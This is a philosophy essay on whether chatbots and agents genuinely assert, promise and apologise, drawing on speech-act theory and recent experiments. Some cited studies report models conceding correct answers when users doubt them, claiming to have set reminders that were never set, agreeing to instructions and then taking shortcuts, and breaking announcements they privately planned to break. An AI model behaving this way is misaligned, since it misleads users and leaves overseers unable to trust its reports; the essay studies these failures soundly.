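A guess doesn't carry discursive responsibility. If a clerk says, "I guess the last train leaves at 23:40", and the traveller asks whether that's true, he can reply that he doesn't know. He couldn't reply that way if he had stated the time without "I guess". But a person who guesses may still be accountable. In one of Marsili's examples, a man at a dinner for co-workers bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together, although he never invited one of them and had begged the other to stay in the office. Nobody can demand that he prove it, but they may well blame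 him for suggesting it. In a debating contest, by contrast, a speaker may have to defend a thesis that everyone knows he rejects, but nobody is entitled to blame him if it is false.

A person can take on both parts of the commitment without asserting anything. The philosopher Peter Pagin imagined someone saying that he hereby commits himself to the proposition that Socrates never existed. This person accepts criticism if Socrates did exist and a duty to defend the proposition, but he hasn't quite claimed that Socrates never existed. Marsili therefore adds that an asserter must present the proposition as true, by performing an act that counts as incorrect if the proposition is false.

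The rail chatbot's reply would be incorrect if the train left at 23:10. It is harder to say whether the chatbot has committed itself to anything. Chatbots respond to challenges, but often badly. In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) describes disputing the product of two large numbers with two chatbots. Google's Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he clearly wasn't, and ChatGPT offered to recompute the answer every time. Piwek thought both responses were appropriate for a machine but nothing like those of a speaker who cares about their contribution. These models are long out of date, but Yao and colleagues found in 2026 that open models also gave up many correct answers when a user expressed doubt.

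However, a clerk who backs down whenever a customer frowns has still asserted something. He has a duty to defend his claim but does so badly. So we can't tell from how a chatbot responds to a challenge whether it has that duty. Marsili's account also requires only that people be entitled to criticise the speaker, not that the criticism hurt. The traveller is plainly entitled to call the chatbot's answer wrong, but it is less clear that she is entitled to blame the chatbot for it.

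In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that machine outputs satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, and that this explains why people feel both that language models can assert things and that they can't. He doesn't defend any one conception. This pluralism fits the table well, and it is less drastic than the view of the philosopher Herman Cappelen, who concludes from the variety of our expectations that we don't need the category of assertion to explain how people use language. But we still have to decide which conception matters for a given purpose. The traveller only needs an output that informs her to catch her train, but whether anyone made a commitment matters if she wants to complain the next morning.

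### Butlin and Viebahn's sanction requirement

For Butlin and Viebahn, assertion is a social practice governed by norms, and a system can take part in it only if the agents it deals with can sanction it. This is in addition to their requirement that its outputs have descriptive functions. As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn think that sanctions are possible only under three conditions:

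1. Hearers keep track of the speaker's credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

A ticket clerk meets all of these conditions. Passengers remember who misdirected them, the clerk checks the timetable partly for that reason, and his job becomes miserable if nobody believes him. Butlin and Viebahn think that some chatbots come close to meeting them. Users can track how accurate and consistent a chatbot is, and people's judgements of its credibility shape its behaviour during post-training. But losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests.

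Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer, which recalibrates itself after enough presses of its feedback button, shows why they require a system to have interests. The thermometer meets their first two conditions, but calling its readings assertions still seems wrong. They don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its environment. They see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about such properties.

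The thermometer example gives their view less support than it seems to, because a thermometer also lacks almost everything else that asserters have. Williams and Bayne point out that it can't explain or defend a reading, doesn't understand the reading in any robust sense, and doesn't switch between informing, asking and joking. To show that interests make the difference, we would need to compare two systems that are alike in these respects, only one of which has interests.

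Some people also assert things when they have almost nothing to lose. A dying man who names his killer to the police makes an assertion, although their disbelief could hardly harm him. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that a speaker only has to be the kind of thing that others can sanction, and that the dying man is. This reply seems fair, but it makes the requirement less about what keeps a particular speaker honest and more about what kind of thing a speaker has to be.

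The sanction they have in mind, a loss of credibility, is also much milder than punishment. *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of accountability for AI, quotes an engineering manager who says "we cannot put an algorithm to jail" and an adviser who sees little point in punishing a machine that nobody can rehabilitate. But a loss of credibility doesn't require jail, and developers can in a sense rehabilitate a model by retraining it. It is doubtful, though, whether being disbelieved or retrained leaves the model any worse off.

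### Systems with memory and apparent preferences

Suppose the rail company lets its chatbot keep a record of past complaints. After several passengers report wrong times, it starts checking the live timetable before answering, and it tells returning customers that it has corrected an earlier mistake. It now responds to its reputation while in use, not only through judgements people made during its training, so it has a better claim to be sensitive to what hearers think of it. But this doesn't give it interests. The thermometer has no interests either, although it too has a simple memory, a count of button presses.

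Preferences would matter more. A chatbot's statements about what it wants are weak evidence of its preferences. Giving something up to protect its credibility would be better evidence. Suppose a planning agent needs a seat for the traveller, and the booking agent ignores partners that have given it false information. The planning agent could get a seat tonight by falsely reporting a medical emergency. It would be treating its credibility as worth protecting if it declined because it would need the booking agent to believe it tomorrow, and did so in a setting unlike any in its training.

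Losing credibility would then hinder the agent's plans, but it might not harm the agent itself. A chess program that loses a game has failed to reach its goal, but few people think the loss harms it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system might only need to care about its environment, which seems to allow for an agent that cares whether the traveller gets home. If having goals in a thin sense is enough for caring, some agents may already come close to meeting the sanction requirement. If caring requires consciousness, giving a system more memory won't help it meet the requirement. We therefore can't apply the requirement by looking only at a system's place in society, because we also have to decide what the system is like inside.

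### Responsibility, agency and personhood

Other critics doubt that a language model is the right kind of thing to assert anything, however well it behaves. René van Woudenberg, Chris Ranalli and Daniel Bracker argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is not an author, partly because it can't take responsibility for the text it produces. They have a point, since the rail chatbot can write "I take full responsibility" without that settling who will pay for the traveller's taxi. The best reply is that being responsible for a claim is different from being responsible for all the harm it causes. A seven-year-old who says that the dog ate the cake has to back up her claim or withdraw it, even though her parents will pay for the cake. A chatbot can also back up its claims and withdraw them, so critics need to say what else responsibility for a claim requires. If they answer that the speaker must understand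 the norms or intend to be bound by them, their objection is no longer a separate one, as Williams and Bayne note.

Reto Gubelmann argues that using language is a way of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms have intentions. He regards language models as mechanisms that serve purposes set from outside, though he says in the title of his paper that speech acts are beyond them "for now". The experiments on planning suggest that some models have states that function partly as intentions do, so his argument depends largely on whether such states count only in an organism. It is fair to question that restriction, since people act on purposes they didn't choose, which evolution and upbringing gave them. Gubelmann's best answer is probably that an organism has something at stake in what it does, which again makes interests the central issue.

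Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, argues that assertion requires personhood. Asserters commit themselves to having good reasons for what they say, and there is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences. These range from mild annoyance to loss of freedom, and they work on people because people have reasons to care about themselves. Schlangen concludes that chatbots produce only "assertion′", which can change what a hearer believes but doesn't entitle her to believe it.

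Schlangen also points out that a person is a single, perishable individual, whereas people can back up a chatbot and restore it. This makes it hard to say what a sanction would apply to. If a thousand copies of the rail chatbot are running and one gives a wrong time, should travellers stop believing that copy, all the copies or the next version too?

One could reply that bad chatbots do face consequences, because customers abandon them and developers retrain them. Schlangen grants that this provides "some semblance of accountability, but only in aggregate". A better reply is that companies have commitments despite having no bodies and no fear of death, and the law could make chatbots legal persons too. Schlangen answers that legal personhood ultimately rests on the responsibility of humans, such as chief executives, and that no one seems willing to accept that responsibility for a chatbot.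 The comparison with companies does show that something can have commitments without being human, but it supports the case for chatbots only if some human takes responsibility for them.

### Mutual respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from how people may treat chatbots. In slightly shortened form, his argument is:

1. Cooperative speakers have discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly.
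2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. Asserting requires the ability to transmit knowledge as people do in the best cases, and this requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
4. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

Almotahari defends the claim about models by appealing to fairness. Suppose a man at a station asks a stranger whether she needs help finding something. She says yes and starts to explain, and he replies that he was just curious and wishes her luck. His reply is disrespectful and shows that he doesn't know how to hold a conversation. When two people cooperate, each owes the other the respect he receives, and anyone who gives none back is free-riding. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still writing owes it no apology. Almotahari reasons that if the chatbot respected the user, she would owe it respect in return,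 and since she owes it none, it doesn't respect her.

Almotahari suggests that chatbots aren't vulnerable in the right way. A person can feel small when others ignore what she is trying to say, but a chatbot can't. Some people feel that they should be polite to chatbots, but he compares this to the discomfort some players feel about hurting video game animals that they know aren't real.

The argument seems to imply that toddlers can't assert things either. Almotahari accepts this because he uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for one way of transmitting knowledge. Toddlers can transmit knowledge in other ways, and so can reliable chatbots, perhaps much as macaques do with their signals.

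Almotahari's inference that chatbots have no respect for us because we owe them none is harder to accept. He defines respect as a disposition to weigh something properly and act accordingly, and a system could have that disposition without minding rudeness. If we found such a system, it would be more natural to conclude that users can't free-ride on it, because rudeness can't harm it, than that it had never taken their goals into account. Almotahari could insist that discursive respect always creates an obligation to return it. But then it is doubtful that cooperative speech requires discursive respect, since a speaker who reliably took the traveller's goals into account would seem cooperative enough to tell her about a train.

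### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think each side in this debate is partly right. The function of chatbots' outputs and chatbots' skill in conversation both support the view that they make assertions. But critics object that chatbots don't understand their words, don't have beliefs and intentions, can't think about their hearers' minds, and don't stand in the right relation to the norms of assertion.

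Cappelen and Dever suggest that a less human-centred theory of assertion would include machines. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever haven't provided such a theory, and doubt that the best theory will count current chatbots as full asserters. But they think that anyone who denies that chatbots can assert things should explain why chatbots seem to.

Williams and Bayne begin their own proposal with a toddler whose father asks what she did today. "Zoo!" she says. She seems to be doing much the same thing as her older brother when he says they went to the zoo. But she may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is and little idea of what her father already knows, and a reputation for accuracy means nothing to her. They call her a proto-asserter because she has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only in part. They compare her to a child who can take a few hesitant steps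 but can't really walk yet.

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots, like toddlers, are proto-asserters, but with different strengths and weaknesses. A chatbot may partly understand "red" from how people use the word, as a blind person can, and it may understand many words better than a toddler does. It is much better than a toddler at defending and explaining what it has said. But its states may be only somewhat like beliefs and intentions, and others can sanction it only in a limited sense. Williams and Bayne don't settle whether chatbots or toddlers are closer to full assertion, but they find it plausible that toddlers are.

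Mitchell Green and Jan Michel doubt that being a speech act comes in degrees. They regard promising, asserting, appointing and betting as "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". This is convincing for bets and appointments. A bookmaker has to know whether a bet is on, and a committee has to know whether it has a chair, so these practices include ways of settling the matter. But nobody needs to settle whether "Zoo!" was an assertion, and doing so would change nothing between the father and his daughter.

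Green and Michel could accept Williams and Bayne's main claim, that children gradually acquire the capacity to assert, and still hold that each utterance either is an assertion or isn't. They could add that the toddler fully performs a simpler act, such as answering a question, rather than partly performing a more complex one. In a related view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Turri ranks conjectures, assertions and guarantees by how much credibility each requires. On this view, a chatbot that can't support full assertions might still make conjectures. But this doesn't fit the rail chatbot's reply very well, because a traveller who asks "Are you sure?" expects a source, and someone who has only made a conjecture doesn't need one.

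Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, objects that chatbots aren't even on the way to assertion. Following Brandom, he distinguishes between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits it. A child learns the norms of speech from people who correct her and hold her to what she says. He argues that a chatbot has mastered a different kind of norm, about which words tend to occur together, rather than partly grasping the norms the child learns, and that its outputs therefore only simulate assertion. He proposes calling these outputs "degenerate speech acts".

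This describes pre-training better than post-training, which can reward an answer for being correct or well supported. Parents apply these standards too when they tell a child that the animal in her book is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. Sambrotta considers this kind of training and thinks it still teaches something statistical. His stronger point is that people who correct a child treat her as answerable for what she said. Engineers can adjust a model's parameters without treating the model as answerable for anything.

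"Proto-assertion" still seems the best description of what the model itself does when it tells the traveller about the train, because it fits both its skill in defending its claims and the doubts about whether it has anything at stake. But the comparison with toddlers doesn't imply that chatbots will develop as children do. Parents hold a toddler to her words a little more each year, partly because she comes to care whether people believe her. A chatbot could become far better at defending its claims without ever caring whether people believe it.

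## Promises and apologies from chatbots

A chatbot can defend a claim about tonight's last train with evidence it already has. But if a traveller wants help leaving on time tomorrow morning and the chatbot writes, "I'll remind you at nine," no evidence in the conversation is enough to fulfil that commitment, because the chatbot itself has to remind the traveller at nine.

### What a promise requires

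The study guide *What is a Speech Act by John Searle* sets out Searle's analysis of promising. Leaving aside some conditions about normal speech and hearing, a speaker makes a sincere promise if:

1. he says that he himself will do something in the future;
2. the hearer would rather he did it than not, and he believes this;
3. it isn't obvious to both of them that he would do it anyway;
4. he intends to do it;
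5. he intends his words to put him under an obligation to do it;
6. he intends the hearer to recognise both of these intentions through the conventional meaning of his words.

Searle relaxed the fourth condition because people can promise insincerely. A lying speaker need only intend his words to make him responsible for intending to do the act. So a chatbot with no intention of reminding anyone might still promise to, but it would have to intend its words to make it responsible in this way. The planning experiments support attributing goals to models in a thin sense, but they are far from showing that models have intentions of this kind.

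Other theories require less of the speaker. Liberman (2020) argues that publicly expressing a resolve commits a speaker just as having the resolve would, even if he lacks it. The commitment comes from what resolving does to those who resolve, so it is doubtful that it extends to a chatbot that could never resolve to do anything. Brendan de Kenessey treats a promise as a proposal to decide together what the speaker will do. His account fits an assistant that asks "Shall I remind you at nine?" and waits for a yes, if the assistant can take part in a decision.

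Promising differs from predicting one's own behaviour, though the words may be the same. "I'll be asleep by nine" is normally a prediction, and a speaker who is still awake at nine was merely wrong, whereas one who promised to call at nine and didn't has let someone down. The hearer can also release the speaker from a promise by saying "Don't bother", but not from a prediction. A chatbot that writes "I may lose track of this in a long conversation" is predicting. "I'll remind you at nine" looks like a promise, because it gives the user a reason not to set an alarm.

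### The reminder in three settings

Whether the chatbot can meet Searle's conditions depends partly on the software around the model. The persistent agent in the table keeps a memory across sessions and can start itself at a set time.

| What a promise needs | Chat with no memory or tools | Assistant with a scheduler | Agent that persists across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future act of the speaker's own | Nothing runs at nine | A stored task can send the reminder | The agent can send it and check that it arrived |
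| An act the hearer wants | Yes, she asked for it | Yes | Yes, and the agent can take account of a change of mind |
| An intention to do it | Nothing that lasts beyond the reply | The stored task does part of an intention's work | A stored goal can guide later steps |
| An obligation on the speaker | Open | Open | Open, but there is a better candidate for what owes the reminder |

Memory alone doesn't help an agent much in keeping a promise to send a reminder. If the agent remembers a traveller's request but runs only when she writes to it, and she next opens the app at eleven, she won't get the reminder until then, even if she needed it earlier.

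Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested how often models promise what their software can't deliver. They collected 293 requests to remind, monitor, call back or remember. Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, run without tools, failed in 45.9% of replies. In most of these failures the model promised something impossible, and in the rest it reported an action that had never happened, such as setting a reminder. The automatic checker was somewhat too strict, but the rate is still at least 31.5% after a cautious correction. Telling the models that they ran only when the user wrote lowered the failure rate to 25.0%.

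With a scheduler, the failure rate was 14.8%. About 8% of the promises that needed the scheduler came without any call to it, so the model wrote "I'll remind you at 9 am" and set up nothing. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, mostly because it declined or explained how users could get the reminder themselves. (It also served as the judge, including of its own replies.)

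Tang and colleagues use the term "empty commitment" for a promise that nothing in the system can carry out. But a clerk who tells a traveller "I'll ring you at nine", forgetting that the phone lines open at ten, has still made a promise, and he owes the traveller an apology. Similarly, if a chatbot says it will send a reminder but has no scheduler, its inability to send one doesn't show that no promise was made. To show that, a critic has to argue that nothing in the system could owe the user a reminder.

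### What the promise would bind

The question of who is speaking is harder for promises than for assertions. "The last train leaves at 23:40" is true or false whoever says it, and anyone with a timetable can defend it or take it back. But we can't say what would count as keeping "I'll remind you at nine" until we know what "I" refers to, and whatever it refers to must still exist at nine.

The trained weights are a poor candidate for the maker of a chatbot's promise, because the same weights serve thousands of conversations at once and nothing in them changes when one conversation contains a promise. The company may also switch to a newer model overnight. The hardware is a poor candidate too, since different machines may handle successive messages. The research organisation Rethink Priorities compares the arrangement to an agency of identical writers, any of whom may write the next line of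 a script.

A chatbot's promise does remain in the conversation where it was made. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such an entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and persists even though no single machine is dedicated to it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little besides the transcript links one step of a conversation to the next. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward a great deal of internal information. In Llama 3 70B, for example, predicting the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions.

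Perhaps a promise doesn't need such rich connections, since a forgetful clerk can keep his promises by checking a diary. But the conversation is too short-lived. If the traveller opens a new chat at half past nine to complain, she will be talking to something that never promised her anything.

People would more naturally say that the character made the promise. If the company calls its assistant Ava, Ava persists across new chats and even a change of model. But Ava appears in thousands of other conversations with no access to this one. The character also doesn't always last. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes persistent agents that resumed a conversation appropriately but identified themselves as the underlying model instead of the character. The study covers one model family, but a similar switch could happen after a promise. If Ava promised the reminder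 and an agent calling itself Claude sends it, the traveller has no complaint, which suggests that the character didn't owe the reminder.

The remaining candidate is the product, meaning the model together with its instructions, memory and scheduler. Only the product can reliably send the reminder, and it continues to exist when the model is replaced. Yet it is odd to say that a bundle of software intended to put itself under an obligation. Whether the company behind it is bound is a separate question. The conversation is the best candidate for what made the promise, and the product is the best candidate for what keeps it, but promising requires the same thing to do both. A persistent agent comes closest to meeting this requirement, because the record of the promise and the means of keeping it belong to the same system.

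### Whether agents do what they say

Such an agent still has to act at the right moment. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, took agents through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 delayed tasks, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00, while other activities went on. The score combines hits (tasks done when due), false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

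The best result was 65.1%. Agents that caught more of the due tasks often also acted when nothing was due, so part of their difficulty was timing. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes a design that separates storing an intention from deciding when to act on it.

Keeping a promise also requires knowing who can cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as assistants in a team's chat channel. The assistant had told one person that it would do a task later, such as booking a room once the agenda was final. When nobody cancelled, the models failed to act in 8 to 64% of runs. When a colleague with no authority over the promise said not to bother, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped it in 83% of runs. The small model Qwen3.5-9B went ahead in 69% of runs even after the person it had promised called the task off. It often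 acknowledged the cancellation and then forgot it.

GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50% to 81% when it was given a paragraph explaining who may cancel a promise. When agents kept a list of what they owed and to whom, four of five models stopped carrying out cancelled promises. Much of the problem therefore seems to be a failure to keep track of promises. However, the researchers wrote the promises themselves and presented them as the assistants' words.

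In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was told to open fifty files one at a time. It agreed in all ten trials, then processed the files in a batch every time. None of the six models tested, all now old, followed such instructions by default. Removing the tools that allowed the shortcut raised compliance to about 75%, so the models could do the work as agreed but took the easier route when there was one, which bookkeeping doesn't explain.

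In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models playing games departed from their announced moves in 56.6% of scenarios. But the researchers chose the announcements, made them non-binding and told the models to maximise their payoffs, and a person might well ignore an announcement that someone else had made for them.

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had each model write a private plan, make an announcement and then act, over ten rounds. Depending on the game, GPT-5.2 broke its announcements between 15.3% and 96.7% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 between 0% and 61.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, the models had already described over 90% of the breaches in their private plans.

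Not all of these were broken promises in Searle's sense. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who alone orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. Llama's agents usually announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Since the other diners didn't want the announced act, "I'll order the expensive dish" wasn't a promise to them. GPT-5.2's agents did the reverse, announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and ended up with 2 each. The games show that a model's announcement can be a poor guide to its next move, but they provide less evidence about how it treats a request that someone is counting on.

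### The case that chatbot apologies are rote

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots' frequent apologies are at best rote apologies, like a bank's recorded "We apologize for the delay". They contrast these with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve features, including accepting responsibility, naming the harm, feeling regret and committing to reform. Many human apologies fall short of Smith's ideal, so Magnus and colleagues base their case on capacities that they think any genuine apology requires.

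Critics of chatbot apologies argue that apologising requires the ability to think of a wrong as one's own. A model learns to write "I" from people who use it of themselves, but hearing someone else say "I am angry" doesn't make a listener think that he is angry himself. Apologising also requires moral agency, because accepting an apology means treating the other party as accountable and able to change on purpose. The critics hold that chatbots can't make plans or sustain relationships. They also point out that chatbots apologise for almost any grievance. When a user opened a conversation by claiming to have lost $130 because of an earlier answer, Microsoft's Copilot said it was really sorry without having been told what the answer was.

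They think it is useful to treat a chatbot's statements as if they were assertions, because doing so directs our attention to the world, much as talk of Orion's belt helps us find stars. They don't think it helps to treat its apologies as real, because that mostly encourages fantasies about the chatbot. They allow that this would change if the apologies reliably tracked whether there had been a mistake, or how serious it was.

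Parts of this argument are out of date. Some agents now keep memories and carry out plans over many sessions, and the experiments on disowned words suggest that some models can partly distinguish what they meant to write from what someone else inserted. The claim about indiscriminate apologies can also be tested. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told an agent how the last round had gone, let it apologise, and then asked for its next move.

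GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after defecting against a cooperative partner, and rarely when the partner had defected against them. Mistral Large 3 apologised at least as readily when it was the victim. What followed an apology for the agent's own one-sided defection also differed:

| Model | Cooperated after apologising | Cooperated without apologising |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | Too few cases |
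| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Too few cases |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | Not reported |

After rounds in which both sides had defected, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time if it apologised and 94% if it didn't, so its apologies predicted less cooperation, while Claude's predicted more. But the researchers had scripted the earlier defections, so no agent had really wronged anyone. The figures also don't show that apologising affected cooperation.

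### An agent that corrects itself

Suppose the traveller's agent sends her reminder an hour late because it used the wrong time zone. It explains the mistake, says it is sorry she missed her train, and writes a rule in its memory to confirm the local time in future, which it then follows. Magnus and colleagues hold that better performance after an apology doesn't show a change of heart, or a decision that the apology expressed. They are clearly right if the improvement came from an engineer who happened to fix the fault that week.

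The case is different if the agent's own rule keeps it from repeating the mistake. Researchers could test this by deleting the rule and checking whether the mistake returned. They could also make confirming the time slow or difficult, since Smith expects a person who apologises to resist temptations to reoffend. If the agent followed its rule despite that pressure, but made the mistake again once the rule was deleted, it would have resolved to change in the same thin sense in which models have goals.

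Its apology would then tell her how the agent was going to behave, which the bank's recording can't do. It still wouldn't show that the agent regretted her missing the train, or that it could take responsibility beyond correcting its own conduct. For a late reminder, that correction may be all she wants. If she had lost a job because of the mistake, she would probably want someone to be sorry.

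## Models as proxies and as quasi-asserters

If a chatbot's reminder arrives too late, the traveller will probably want an apology from the company that runs the chatbot, not from the chatbot itself. Perhaps the company was speaking to her through it. In a proxy assertion, one party (the principal) asserts something through another party or a device, as a president does through a press secretary. If chatbots are proxies, their outputs can be real speech acts even if the chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, because someone else is the speaker.

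### Sending a child for flour

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) describes a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know what it will cost or which brands the shop sells, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to adapt to what she finds and speak well enough to buy the flour, but she doesn't need an adult's general competence. If someone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, it is Bart who has to answer.

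Nickel divides machine speech in the same way. The machine determines the content of the message, and the force comes from the person or company that deployed the machine, if it comes from anyone. Programs of the time often filled gaps in prepared sentences, but even these could produce messages that nobody had thought of, such as driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk. Nickel excludes thermometers because they contribute too little to the message.

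Arora's version of the proxy account, which Williams and Bayne discuss, covers talking thermometers and clocks. This is fairly plausible, since a railway that puts a talking clock on a platform seems to be telling passengers the time. But then being a proxy doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a talking clock.

The proxy account also helps answer an objection about lying. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine can't really assert anything, because it can't decide to say something it doesn't believe; if it prints the wrong thing, it has broken down. Nickel replies with the example of a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The system is working as designed, and its directions are insincere. The example works, but the retailer and the engineers are the dishonest ones, which suggests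 that they are misleading the driver.

### Fines from a camera and from a robot

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, ask what a proxy must intend when speaking for someone else. They start with a clerk who writes to a taxpayer on behalf of the state of Missouri. She owed $1,432 but paid only $1,234, so the clerk asks for the remaining $198 and warns her of a surcharge. On Grice's account, the clerk must intend her to recognise that he intends to inform her. Green and Michel think he doesn't need this intention, because the state has already committed itself to demanding whatever its tax rules imply. He only has to apply that commitment to her case, with the state's authority.

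Green and Michel next imagine a German municipality that uses a system called Traffic I to detect speeding drivers with cameras and mail them €50 fines. Its letters signal that a driver owes money, since the municipality designed them to convey this. But they doubt that Traffic I asserts this. They require a speaker to have objectives, a weaker substitute for intentions, and they think Traffic I lacks the mental representations that objectives involve.

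Its imaginary successor, RobotCop, patrols the hard shoulder, stops drivers, asks why they were speeding and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to €20. Green and Michel think the best explanation of such behaviour would credit RobotCop with beliefs and objectives. They conclude that it could perform speech acts on the police department's behalf, even if it never aimed for drivers to recognise its objectives. In outline, they argue:

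1. Some machines signal things in sentences as proxies, within the limits of what their principals are committed to.
2. A machine that does this performs speech acts.
3. So some machines perform speech acts.

They support the first premise with Traffic I. But the second premise then implies that Traffic I performs speech acts too, which they doubt. They could limit the second premise to machines with objectives, but then Traffic I could no longer support the first. The argument would depend on RobotCop, which they describe only as technologically possible. Today's agents resemble RobotCop more than Traffic I, since they ask questions and use discretion, and experiments on planning suggest that some models have goals in a thin sense. It is still unclear whether that is enough for them to have objectives.

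### Conduit or speaker

According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of proxy. One reads out a script and is at most a conduit for the principal's assertion. The other is free to interpret the principal and speak for them. This second proxy seems to make assertions about what the principal believes, and others can sanction her if those assertions are unwarranted.

Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives real examples of two kinds of spokesperson. In 2017 Barack Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis repeated a prepared statement that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ordered surveillance of a US citizen. He could have done this without knowing anything about surveillance. In 2015 Marie Harf of the State Department answered an interviewer's questions about how the Obama administration planned to defeat the Islamic State, which required her to understand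 the policy and explain it in her own words.

Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots fit neither kind of proxy. Treating a chatbot like Lewis ignores its ability to explain and defend what it writes, and nobody prepared its statement. If it is instead like Harf, it has to understand its principal's views and be open to sanctions for misrepresenting them, which are the demands the proxy account was supposed to avoid.

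This objection is strong if the proxy account is meant to explain everything a chatbot does, but a defender could claim less. Ludwig points out that when a spokesperson chooses her own words, we attribute the gist to the principal, but not the exact wording. Similarly, a rail company could commit itself in advance to whatever its timetable shows, and assert through its chatbot that the last train leaves at 23:40, however the chatbot phrases it. The chatbot's own contribution might be only a proto-assertion. The proxy account would then explain who is committed to the departure time, while other theories would explain the chatbot's skill in conversation.

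### Who the principal is

On Ludwig's account, a principal has to authorise the proxy, and the audience has to understand the arrangement and know that this proxy has the authority. The principal doesn't have to do anything when the proxy speaks, and may even be asleep or dead.

A group can also assert something that none of its members believes. Ludwig imagines a chess club that will meet in the library on Fridays if the library is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. A different third of the members rejects each condition, so each condition passes with two thirds of the vote. The club can then sincerely announce that all three conditions hold, though every member thinks one of them doesn't. So the fact that nobody at the rail company has any belief about the 23:40 train is not an objection to the proxy account.

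The best candidate for the principal depends on how people are using the model.

| Use | Best candidate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | The developer | It has no position on most of what people ask |
| Company's support chatbot | The company | The chatbot may go beyond its authority |
| Personal agent | The user | Recipients may not know that an agent is writing |
| Text posted as one's own | The person who posts it | They may not have read it |

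Williams and Bayne see no clear principal for whom a general chatbot speaks. They cite Freiman's observation that an algorithm generates the replies with no person directly involved, unlike a recorded "Please mind the gap" or a phone reading out a text from the user's brother. If a chatbot tells one user that a poet was born in March and another user that it was May, it would be odd to accuse the developer of contradicting itself. The user isn't the principal either, since she would then be telling herself something she doesn't know.

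The remaining candidates for the speaker are the people who wrote the training text. They may be the reason the chatbot's words have their ordinary meanings, but they never authorised it to speak for them, and its readers don't know who they are. Nickel observes that driving directions draw on maps of land that people have divided up and planned for thousands of years. Yet the surveyor who mapped a street isn't telling today's driver to turn into it. Writers have a better claim to be speaking when a system passes on a particular text of theirs. Nickel regards programs that translate or summarise as media for someone else's message, much like a telephone.

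A company that puts a support chatbot on its enquiries page has authorised it, and customers understand what it is for. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks proxy accounts fail for sophisticated chatbots, but even he accepts that a person who orders something through Alexa is dealing with Amazon. The extent of a chatbot's authority is less clear. In 2013, Nickel foresaw that an airline whose ticket-selling program had missed a price rise might disown the agreements the program had made. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar attempt by Air Canada to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's advice.

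Ludwig allows principals to disavow anything that exceeds the proxy's authority, and details of wording they never intended. But if a principal knows what the proxy said and has had a chance to object, people may take silence as endorsement. A company that stores its chatbot's conversations without reading them is between these two cases, because it doesn't know what the chatbot has said but could easily find out.

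Some of what a support chatbot writes seems to have no speaker. When a press secretary jokes with reporters, she is speaking for herself. But if a rail company's chatbot writes "I love a night train", the company hasn't asserted that it loves night trains, and it is doubtful that the chatbot can speak for itself.

*Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) describes a shift from programs that look things up to personal agents that act for their users. OpenAI's Dots, for example, can send email and buy things through a user's accounts. The traveller, who was the audience when the rail company's chatbot answered her, becomes the principal when her own agent writes to a hotel.

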